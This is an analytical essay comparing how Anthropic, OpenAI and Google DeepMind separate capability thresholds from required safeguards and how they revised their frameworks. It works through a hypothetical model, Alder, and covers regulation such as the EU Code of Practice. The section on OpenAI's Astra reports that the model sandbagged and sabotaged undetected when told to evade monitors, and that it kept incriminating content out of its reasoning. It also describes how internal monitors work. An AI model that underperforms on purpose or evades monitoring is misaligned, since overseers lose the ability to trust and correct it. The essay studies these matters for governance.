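| Lower limit on safeguards | None stated | More protective than the rival's |
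| What the company must disclose | The overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own | The change, and information showing that its safeguards are still better than the rival's |
| Further duty | Invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government | None stated |

If a rival released a model as capable as Larch but without a classifier, anyone who wanted help with a pathogen could use that model instead, so removing Larch's classifier would probably do little extra harm. Larch would still be over the threshold, and its developer would have to admit that a dangerous model had weaker safeguards than it had promised.

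But every other developer can reason the same way. If two companies both followed OpenAI's lower limit, they couldn't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to keep its safeguards above the other's. The limit also lets the least careful developer decide roughly how much protection everyone else provides, though. Anthropic's footnote has no such limit, and Anthropic could invoke it on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. If the rival later improved its safeguards, OpenAI would have to improve its own to stay ahead, while Anthropic's footnote doesn't mention restoring the safeguards it had reduced.

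Anthropic's clause requires the company to admit more than OpenAI's does. Anthropic would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, which is close to the declaration in METR's original escape clause. OpenAI could satisfy its clause by announcing that it had adjusted its safeguards and that they were still better than another developer's.

### Two decisions about insiders

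On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to narrow which of its own employees the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all employees working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders. Days later, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

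Anthropic uses "sophisticated insider" in an unusual sense, to mean someone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore covers basic insiders, who have neither and would have to break in to reach the weights, but not employees who have access or could request it. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the groups that the standard should stop, so a reader who skipped the footnote would wrongly think it covers all employees.

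The weapons threshold, the deployment standard and the name "ASL-3" all stayed the same. Anthropic said the weapons scenarios it worried about involved many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, too few to affect the risk much.

The first part of this explanation overlooks that one employee could leak the weights online for many people to use. Anthropic couldn't undo such a leak the way it can fix a jailbreak. The second part depends on numbers that Anthropic did not give. If 50 employees had the necessary access and each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. The true figure could be far lower, but limiting access to a small group does not by itself make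 it negligible.

The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic could not meet the old standard by the launch. But a company about to be bound by its own policy would also be expected to read the wording closely, and the changelog doesn't show which explanation is right. Anthropic published the change, the reason for it and a marked-up copy of the policy before the launch. Still, someone who heard only that Opus 4 had "ASL-3 protection" could not have known that the term had come to mean less the week before.

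Eleven months later, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. Its framework had recommended RAND's level 2 for models that could help with CBRN weapons, severe cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. Version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google DeepMind gives examples of the additional measures:

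- teams dedicated to insider risk
- background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
- red-teaming that imitates well-resourced attackers
- a round-the-clock search for intruders

The three thresholds kept their definitions. Any model that had already reached one would therefore come under the higher recommendation without new tests.

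Google DeepMind gave almost no reason for the change. The changelog mentions protection against non-state actors and insiders, and this was the company's only version of the framework without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI team member. The text beside the CBRN threshold still gives the old argument for level 2, that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be skilled at stealing it. That argument doesn't explain why the company now recommends measures against insiders and well-resourced groups. It also overlooks that a thief can pass the weights to someone else, which would have been a good reason for the change.

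The higher level is also less binding than it looks, because 2+ only "may include" the listed measures, and the company can still choose weaker security that matches its competitors'. By contrast, OpenAI's competitor clause requires it to do better than the competitor.

### Thresholds below the threshold

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for models that could cause "significant" but not "severe" harm. A TCL marks a lesser danger that warrants its own safeguards, whereas an alert threshold only indicates that a CCL may be near. A model that reaches a TCL gets an assessment of the risk remaining after safeguards but doesn't need a safety case, and the framework recommends no particular security level for it.

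One TCL concerns CBRN weapons and the other stealth and situational awareness. The second applies when Google DeepMind cannot rule out that a model, without further safeguards, could significantly undermine human control. It replaces the exploratory treatment of misalignment in earlier versions of the framework. The company will periodically assess such models, including their riskier uses inside Google, and add measures such as monitoring their written reasoning if the remaining risk is too high.

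This partly fixes a weakness of having one threshold per danger, which is that a model just below the threshold needs only the ordinary safeguards. The GovAI reviewer welcomed it for that reason but pointed out that the CBRN TCL and CCL differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which the framework doesn't explain well enough to tell them apart in practice. The reviewer also found the definition of the stealth TCL vague, and thought it arguably the most important one to get right. It also seems odd to classify the undermining of human control as harm that is not severe. Google DeepMind would presumably answer that misalignment becomes severe only when a model can also speed up or automate AI research, a capability that has its own CCLs.

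### From requirements to recommendations

Anthropic changed the relation between thresholds and safeguards much more in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy still has a table of thresholds, but each threshold now has one set of safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do and another that it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

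The following table compares these with what Anthropic had required, or expected to require, at the nearest thresholds in version 2.2.

| Danger | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0: Anthropic's plan | Version 3.0: recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Both ASL-3 standards | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
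| New chemical and biological weapons | Both ASL-4 standards expected | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | The same for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | ASL-3 security and a case about misaligned goals | Risk reports on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on monitoring | A strong argument that models will not carry out such sabotage |
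| Automated AI research | At least ASL-4 security; a case about misaligned goals expected | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review | A strong argument covering state attackers, insiders and the models themselves, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |

Some of the thresholds changed. The weapons rows no longer mention nuclear and radiological weapons. The sabotage row depends partly on how much a company relies on its models and what it lets them access, so Anthropic calls the first column "capability or usage" thresholds. A model could cross the sabotage threshold without becoming more capable if its developer gave it more access.

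For new weapons, however, the dangers described in 2025 and 2026 are similar enough to compare, and Anthropic's commitment clearly weakened. In 2025, Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 protection. In 2026, it planned to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and it moved security able to withstand state hackers into the column of recommendations. It never wrote the ASL-4 standard. According to Appendix B, specific lists of controls had proved too rigid for future capabilities, so Anthropic now uses "ASL" only to describe protections it already has.

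Anthropic's reason for the change was a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. This is a serious argument against an unconditional promise to stop, but it is less convincing against promising particular protections, because a company can build some of them while it continues to train models. Security against leading states might well be the exception, since it could be so slow and expensive to achieve that promising it would amount to promising a pause.

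Appendix A sets out what Anthropic will do in response to competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary.
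- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do at least as well, but will not necessarily delay anything.

This reverses the old footnote in version 2.2, which required Anthropic's safeguards unless a careless rival gave it grounds to lower them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must delay only when it is well ahead or when all its rivals are demonstrably careful. Neither condition holds in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic was preparing for. "Highly capable" also refers to automating the work of large research teams, so a model that could help design a new pathogen but couldn't automate that work would trigger neither promise to delay.

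In return, Anthropic took on new duties to explain itself. Every three to six months it must publish a risk report that discusses whether its models have crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the corresponding recommendations. If it justifies going ahead largely by the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The old footnote required no special approval. But the main test is now whether an argument is "strong", and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

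### When Anthropic moved the thresholds instead

Over the next five months, Anthropic revised the thresholds for new weapons and automated research but left the corresponding safeguards essentially unchanged. Revising a threshold can change a company's obligations as much as revising the safeguards.

Version 3.3, from 26 May 2026, rewrote the threshold for new weapons. Previously, a model reached it if it could significantly help, for example, an expert-backed team obtain and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace one of the world's leading specialists, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could do the whole job without recruiting one. Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds of these specialists. The weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19. The new version therefore seems to require more ability but less harm,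 so it is hard to say which models would meet one version and not the other. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind.

The threshold for automated research changed twice. Under version 3.0, a model reached it if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified that AI capabilities as a whole must advance twice as fast. Under version 3.4, from 8 July, a model also reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

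In Version 3.4, Anthropic also specified that AI would not cross this part of the threshold by speeding up research only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. Suppose that effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, but that without AI its growth would have fallen to threefold. If AI tools double the pace of progress, two years of threefold growth happen in one, and effective compute still grows ninefold. Anthropic would not count this because it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. That is a reasonable definition of what it fears, but it means that a model could be doing a very large share of the research while remaining below this part of the threshold.

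That definition also determines which models count as "highly capable", and therefore when Anthropic must delay under Appendix A and when it must submit a heavily redacted risk report to outside review. A company could relax all of these duties by editing the threshold, without changing the list of safeguards.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, and OpenAI had still not updated the framework when the first Critical model arrived.

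| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its forthcoming model Astra |
| 18 August | Described its new security and monitoring rules, and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

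On 1 September OpenAI kept the threshold unchanged, applying the same two conditions it had published in 2025. It explained that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the announcement of 7 August, reports that the company paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls. These included isolated test environments, limited network access and encryption of the weights. Work that met the controls could continue. OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra.

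By 18 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

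The announcement of 1 September comes closest to a standard. According to OpenAI, the safeguards had to cover two routes to severe harm, during development and before release. They had to "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems or carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. They also had to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself, which had to meet a very high standard of alignment as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company allowed internal use only after the model had passed alignment tests, starting with a restricted group.

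Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what "specified" means. In its favour, it named new controls on the day it announced the possible rating, stopped work that did not meet them, and delayed some of its largest training runs at considerable cost. The framework did not require it to publish the standard. By 18 August it had defined stronger security rules and started implementing them, and some of the work on Astra already met them. But OpenAI described these rules as requirements for particular workloads, not as a general Critical standard that it would apply to the next such model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document about legal requirements, had left the company's own approach to the most serious risks to the Preparedness Framework.

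In the three announcements before the release, OpenAI also did not say what test results would have been bad enough to stop it. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers planted tempting targets around tasks that were extremely hard or impossible. Sol went after the targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These are large improvements, and OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the phrase the framework already used for High.

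Some of the evidence also counts against monitoring, one of the safeguards. The system card reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI relies mainly on alignment and treats monitoring as a second layer. But six days after the release, it added a warning to the card that seeing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

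eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, written while the largest run was still on hold, suggested that the bigger test would be whether the next framework made the emergency safeguards permanent. Until a company does that, it can relax them for a later Critical model without amending any published rule.

### Correcting a standard and weakening it

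Google DeepMind's change is the best example of why it helps to keep capability thresholds separate from safeguard standards. The company could fix weak security without reconsidering which capabilities are dangerous. Anthropic used the same separation to protect Opus 4's weights against fewer people. Separation made both changes equally easy, but it also made Anthropic's easier to criticise. Because the weapons threshold had not changed, anyone who read the changelog could see that the same capability now required less protection, and could dispute the reason. With a single danger score, the same decision could have made it look as if the model had become safer.

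Versions of a framework are easy to compare only while either the threshold or the required safeguards stay the same. Anthropic lowered its planned protection against new weapons in February 2026 and rewrote the threshold in May, so by June readers could no longer make a simple comparison with 2025. Anthropic's records were also least helpful for the largest change, version 3.0. Its list of versions includes a marked-up copy for the footnote about insiders and for each small update since version 3.0, but version 3.0 itself has only a two-sentence changelog entry with a link to an explanation.

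Anthropic narrowed its security standard when Opus 4 was nearly ready, and OpenAI worked out its Critical safeguards while Astra was already in training. A company that waits this long knows more about the danger, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. But it also knows which safeguards it has ready and how much a delay would cost, and it can set the standard accordingly. METR had asked in 2023 for policies that nobody could change hastily. Anthropic's board must approve any change. In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised to publish changes before they took effect, but version 3.0 allows publication on the same day, so the company could announce a weaker standard and release a model under it that day.

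## One model under all three frameworks

At the end of 2025, Anthropic was working under version 2.2 of its policy, OpenAI under version 2 and Google DeepMind under version 3.0. All three frameworks defined dangerous capabilities separately from safeguards, but they would not have treated the same model in the same way. Suppose each company had trained an identical model called Alder, and tests without safeguards had established three facts about it:

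- It can help someone with basic science training make a known biological weapon that could kill thousands of people.
- It works like a mid-career research engineer when a researcher tells it what to do, but it cannot replace an entry-level researcher.
- It cannot attack well-defended networks or find useful software flaws on its own, and it gives human hackers little help.

| Alder's abilities | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
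|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Passes CBRN-3 | Passes High | Passes the CBRN threshold |
| AI research | Below AI R&D-4, but probably past the software checkpoint | Passes High | Below both thresholds, unless its use has already sped up AI progress |
| Hacking | No threshold to pass | Below High | Below the threshold |

The biology result depends partly on the weapon Alder could help someone make. If it were only a toxin that might kill a few people, Alder would still fit the wording of OpenAI's threshold, which refers to known biological threats. But it would not meet Google DeepMind's threshold, which requires additional expected harm "at severe scale".

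A model can match a mid-career engineer, the comparison in OpenAI's threshold, and still be unable to replace a beginner, as Anthropic's requires. OpenAI's threshold describes an assistant that helps researchers as much as giving each of them a mid-career engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. The researchers can still choose the tasks and check the results. Anthropic's threshold requires the model to do a whole job, so it is probably harder to reach.

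A model reaches Google DeepMind's lower research threshold if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. A newly trained model can't have done that yet, so Alder might reach the threshold after months of use without any change to its weights. Google DeepMind can act sooner if it judges that a model will reach the threshold.

### What each company would have to do

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
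|---|---|---|---|
| Security safeguards | ASL-3 Security Standard, required | High security controls, required | RAND's level 2, recommended |
| Deployment safeguards | ASL-3 Deployment Standard | Misuse safeguards at the High standard, for external use | Safety case, for external use |
| Further training? | Yes, with ASL-3 security | Yes, with High security controls | Yes, with level 2 or other security it finds adequate |
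| Internal use? | Yes, with ASL-3 security, access controls and monitoring | Yes, with High security controls | Yes, with the same security as for training |
| Release as an online service? | Yes, if it meets both standards and is far enough from the next thresholds | Yes, if OpenAI's leadership accepts the remaining risk | Yes, if a governance body approves the safety case |

All three companies could train, use and release Alder, but most of the conditions they would have to meet come from its biology ability. Its engineering ability adds no conditions for OpenAI because it requires the same security controls as its biology ability.

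If Alder had no biology capabilities, the companies' duties would differ much more. OpenAI would still have to apply its High security controls. Anthropic would only have to aim to meet or nearly meet the ASL-3 Security Standard and start testing for the full research threshold. Google DeepMind would have no threshold to respond to until Alder had sped up research or seemed likely to.

The frameworks also differ on what happens if the security isn't ready. Anthropic must pause training of any model at least as capable as Alder. OpenAI requires security controls during development but a halt only at Critical, so its framework doesn't settle whether Alder's training could continue. Google DeepMind could continue training if it decided that its existing security was adequate, for instance because that security matched what other companies applied to similar models.

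### If only employees use it

If the company kept Alder for its own staff, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks would require no safeguards against misuse of its biological knowledge, because both require them only for external deployment. Anthropic's deployment standards also cover internal use, but there they allow access controls and monitoring in place of intensive red-teaming. Only Anthropic's framework would therefore require the company to watch for an employee seeking Alder's help with a weapon.

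Alder might also write much of the code for its successor, and if it had misaligned goals, it could sabotage that work. None of the three frameworks would clearly require the company to show that such sabotage was unlikely. Anthropic's case about misaligned goals starts at AI R&D-4, OpenAI's misalignment safeguards start at High in cybersecurity, and Google DeepMind's internal safety case starts at the research threshold that Alder hasn't yet reached.

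OpenAI's framework comes closest to covering this case. If a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any Tracked Category, one "potential response" is to require a safeguards report on misalignment. Alder is High in two categories, but OpenAI was still studying long-range autonomy and had not set a threshold for it, so it would have considerable freedom to decide whether the response applied.

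Outsiders might also learn less about a model that the company never released. Anthropic would have to notify the US government that Alder needed more than ASL-2 protection, and it expected to share test details with the government instead of publishing them. Future of Life Institute (2025) found no written rule requiring OpenAI to notify any outside body when a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments only if a model that has passed a threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to the public.

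### If anyone can download the weights

Now suppose the company wants to publish Alder's weights. Security safeguards could no longer keep the weights secret, and the company could not monitor users or close their accounts. Anyone could also fine-tune the model to stop it from refusing requests.

Anthropic's policy does not explicitly ban publishing weights, but according to a footnote, the red-teaming tests may be "difficult or impossible" to pass if the company does so. Since Alder must pass such tests before general release, the policy would almost certainly rule out publishing Alder's weights.

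OpenAI lists the release of weights among the changes that can require new capability and safeguards reports. Its testers should fine-tune the model first, since anyone who downloads it could do the same. After release, OpenAI could not monitor how Alder was used or vouch for everyone who downloaded it. It might still try to erase the dangerous knowledge from the model, which is one of its example safeguards. That safeguard would fail if fine-tuning could bring the knowledge back. Otherwise, Alder would no longer cross the biology threshold.

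The distinction between capabilities and safeguards is therefore much less useful for models with published weights. A classifier or an account ban can make a dangerous model safer to offer as a service, but a safeguard that still works after the weights are published has to change what people can get the model itself to do.

Even without its biological knowledge, Alder would remain High in AI self-improvement, and OpenAI's security controls for High models include strictly limited access. The framework doesn't explain how a company could limit access to a model it had published. Its clause about rivals with weak safeguards wouldn't help much either, because OpenAI would still have to protect Alder better than the rival protected its own model.

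Only Google DeepMind's framework explicitly allows for publishing a model's weights. The company can accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publication outweigh the risks. It would still need an approved safety case, which may take into account what other public models can do. Google DeepMind could therefore argue that Alder would add little risk if a similar model were already free to download, but not if Alder, with the same capabilities, were the first such model.

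### Three different baselines

To decide whether Alder gives meaningful help with a weapon, each company has to compare it with what people could do otherwise. Anthropic uses the online resources of 2023 as its baseline. OpenAI uses unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI and gives no date.

Suppose volunteers with basic training draft plans for making a pathogen, and experts mark the plans out of 100. With help from a weaker model than Alder, they average 45. Their invented scores without it depend on what else they may use:

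| Baseline | Score without the model | Score with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tools of 2021 | 20 | 45 | 2.25 times |
| Google DeepMind: no generative AI | 22 | 45 | 2.05 times |
| Anthropic: online resources of 2023 | 25 | 45 | 1.80 times |

If every company set its threshold at double the baseline score, Alder would cross OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds but not Anthropic's. The companies don't share such a threshold. The choice of baseline would hardly matter if Alder raised the score to 80, but it matters for borderline models, which also have the least certain test results.

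Anthropic doesn't specify whether the resources of 2023 include that year's chatbots. In a footnote, it says that its policy measures risk relative to "the world in 2023", which suggests that the chatbots are included, and acknowledges that the comparison is hard to make in practice. OpenAI's 2021 baseline is clearer because the public had no comparable chatbots that year.

The baselines will also diverge over time. If somebody publishes a detailed laboratory guide next year, people will be able to do more without generative AI, so Google DeepMind's baseline will rise. Anthropic's and OpenAI's baselines are tied to fixed dates and won't change, so a model that only repeats the guide could count as providing uplift. A fixed date also makes testing harder, because testers can forbid volunteers to use chatbots but can't easily give them the internet of 2021.

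### Requirements, recommendations and judgement calls

Anthropic's security standard requires Alder to be very difficult for a criminal gang to steal. Google DeepMind recommends RAND's level 2, which RAND considers too weak against criminal syndicates. OpenAI requires particular practices, such as a security team on call around the clock and multi-person approval for changes to critical infrastructure, but it doesn't specify which attackers these should stop.

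OpenAI's list is the easiest of the three to audit, because an auditor can check whether two people approved a change but has to judge whether Anthropic's defences would hold. Google DeepMind's commitment is the weakest, because the company only recommends level 2 and can do less.

The deployment standards leave more to judgement. Suppose testers need 40 hours to find a jailbreak that gets useful weapons advice from Alder. Anthropic would have to decide whether realistic attackers could "consistently" get such help and how quickly it could fix the problem. OpenAI would have to decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google DeepMind whether the remaining increase in risk was acceptable. None of the frameworks specifies how many hours would be enough, so the three companies could make different decisions about the same model, with the same evidence, without breaking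 their own rules.

Anthropic and OpenAI specify who makes the final decision, but Google DeepMind's version 3.0 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". It also introduces its conditions for accepting risk with "if, for example", so a model might be acceptable on other grounds.

### How many other companies separated the two

METR's surveys are the best record of whether other companies adopted the distinction. The first, in August 2024, compared only the three frameworks discussed so far. The second, in March 2025, covered twelve companies. When METR updated it that December, the number of policies with capability thresholds was still nine, but the numbers with deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development had each risen by one.

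These counts can't establish how many companies had separated the two questions, because a policy may contain both thresholds and safeguards and still mix them up. The excerpts that METR quotes are more informative. They suggest four approaches:

| Approach | Companies |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds, with safeguards described separately | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, G42, Magic (in outline) |
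| Risk levels that mitigations can lower | Microsoft, Meta |
| Pass marks for how the model behaves | xAI |
| No capability thresholds | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |

Microsoft's policy resembles OpenAI's from 2023. It bases security on a model's score before mitigation and aims to keep the risk at medium after mitigation. A model can rate low for CBRN by not responding to questions about CBRN attacks. If Microsoft tested Alder after training it to refuse these questions, the rating could fall to low even though Alder still had the knowledge to answer them.

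xAI goes further in this direction. For biology and chemistry, its standard for release is that the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. Alder could meet it by refusing 96 questions out of 100, however good its other four answers were. METR counts this as a capability threshold, but it mainly measures a safeguard.

Amazon defines its thresholds separately from its safety and security measures, but it retests the model with those measures in place to see whether it still reaches the threshold. This is close to the method OpenAI abandoned as flawed. It could work better at Amazon if the testers try to defeat the safeguards, since Amazon's stated aim is to prevent malicious users from reliably drawing out the capability.

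By this count, only half of the twelve companies had clearly separated capability thresholds from safeguards, and Magic had not yet published its full set of mitigations. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of company policies, lists six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but have not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public framework from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud either.

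### The Seoul commitments

The commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 required them to set thresholds at which severe risks, in the text METR quotes, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They did not require companies to define capability thresholds. Companies must explain how mitigations will keep risks within the thresholds they set, and may continue developing or deploying a model only if the residual risks stay below those thresholds. If no mitigation can achieve that, they must not develop or deploy the model.

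The Seoul thresholds are mostly thresholds for risk, so a good enough classifier could bring Alder below one, as it could have lowered a post-mitigation score under OpenAI's 2023 framework. Under the three frameworks of late 2025, Alder would stay above the capability threshold, and the classifier would help make its release acceptable. The decision might be the same, but only the late 2025 approach leaves a record that Alder is dangerous without its classifier.

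The wording allows both approaches, since a company can use a capability threshold to identify risks that would be intolerable without mitigation. That probably made it easier for companies with different methods to sign, but it also let a company keep its commitment without separating the two questions.

### The EU Code of Practice

*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a European Commission press release from 10 July 2025, describes the code as a voluntary tool that 13 independent experts developed to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter concerns only the most advanced models. The chapter's chairs expected it to apply to about 5–15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the text.

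The Code calls its thresholds "systemic risk tiers". Measure 4.1, as quoted by METR, requires companies to define these tiers in terms of model capabilities and allows them to add other measures, such as a model's tendencies or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable. Measure 1.1 requires companies to describe in general terms the safety and security mitigations they would need "once each systemic risk tier is reached". The Seoul commitments had not required this mapping from thresholds to safeguards. The Code has separate commitments for safety mitigations and security mitigations, much like the division between deployment and security safeguards.

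The Code also keeps an assessment of residual risk. The company identifies and analyses the risks, then decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds mitigations and repeats the assessment. Alder could therefore stay in the same capability tier while the company's judgement of the model's risk changed from unacceptable to acceptable.

The companies' frameworks would have lacked some of the tiers that the Code requires. For each risk, it requires at least one tier above any the model has reached. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 had only one CBRN threshold, so once Alder had passed it, the company would need to define a higher one. Anthropic and OpenAI already had higher tiers, CBRN-4 and Critical respectively. The Code also requires companies to address four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's version 2.2 had no threshold for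 cyberattacks or manipulation, and OpenAI's version 2 had none for manipulation. To follow the Code, both would need to add these tiers to their frameworks or define them in another document.

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning, taking into account how the company releases the model. If the company published Alder's weights, it could hardly rely on refusals that a user could remove in a few hours.

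Companies still choose how much risk to accept, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. But CSET argues that fixing the criteria beforehand stops a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. That may be too optimistic, because companies can amend their frameworks. Under the Code, they must record in a changelog how and why they changed a framework, and confirm the framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. If the two-week rule also covers amendments, it would have ruled out a change like the one Anthropic made to its insider footnote days before launching Claude Opus 4.

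California's SB 53 makes a similar distinction in law. In the passages that METR quotes, it requires large developers to describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they apply mitigations based on assessment results, and how they review both before deploying a model or using it extensively internally. But each developer chooses its own thresholds and mitigations, so a company could comply by describing much weaker safeguards for Alder than any of the three frameworks required.
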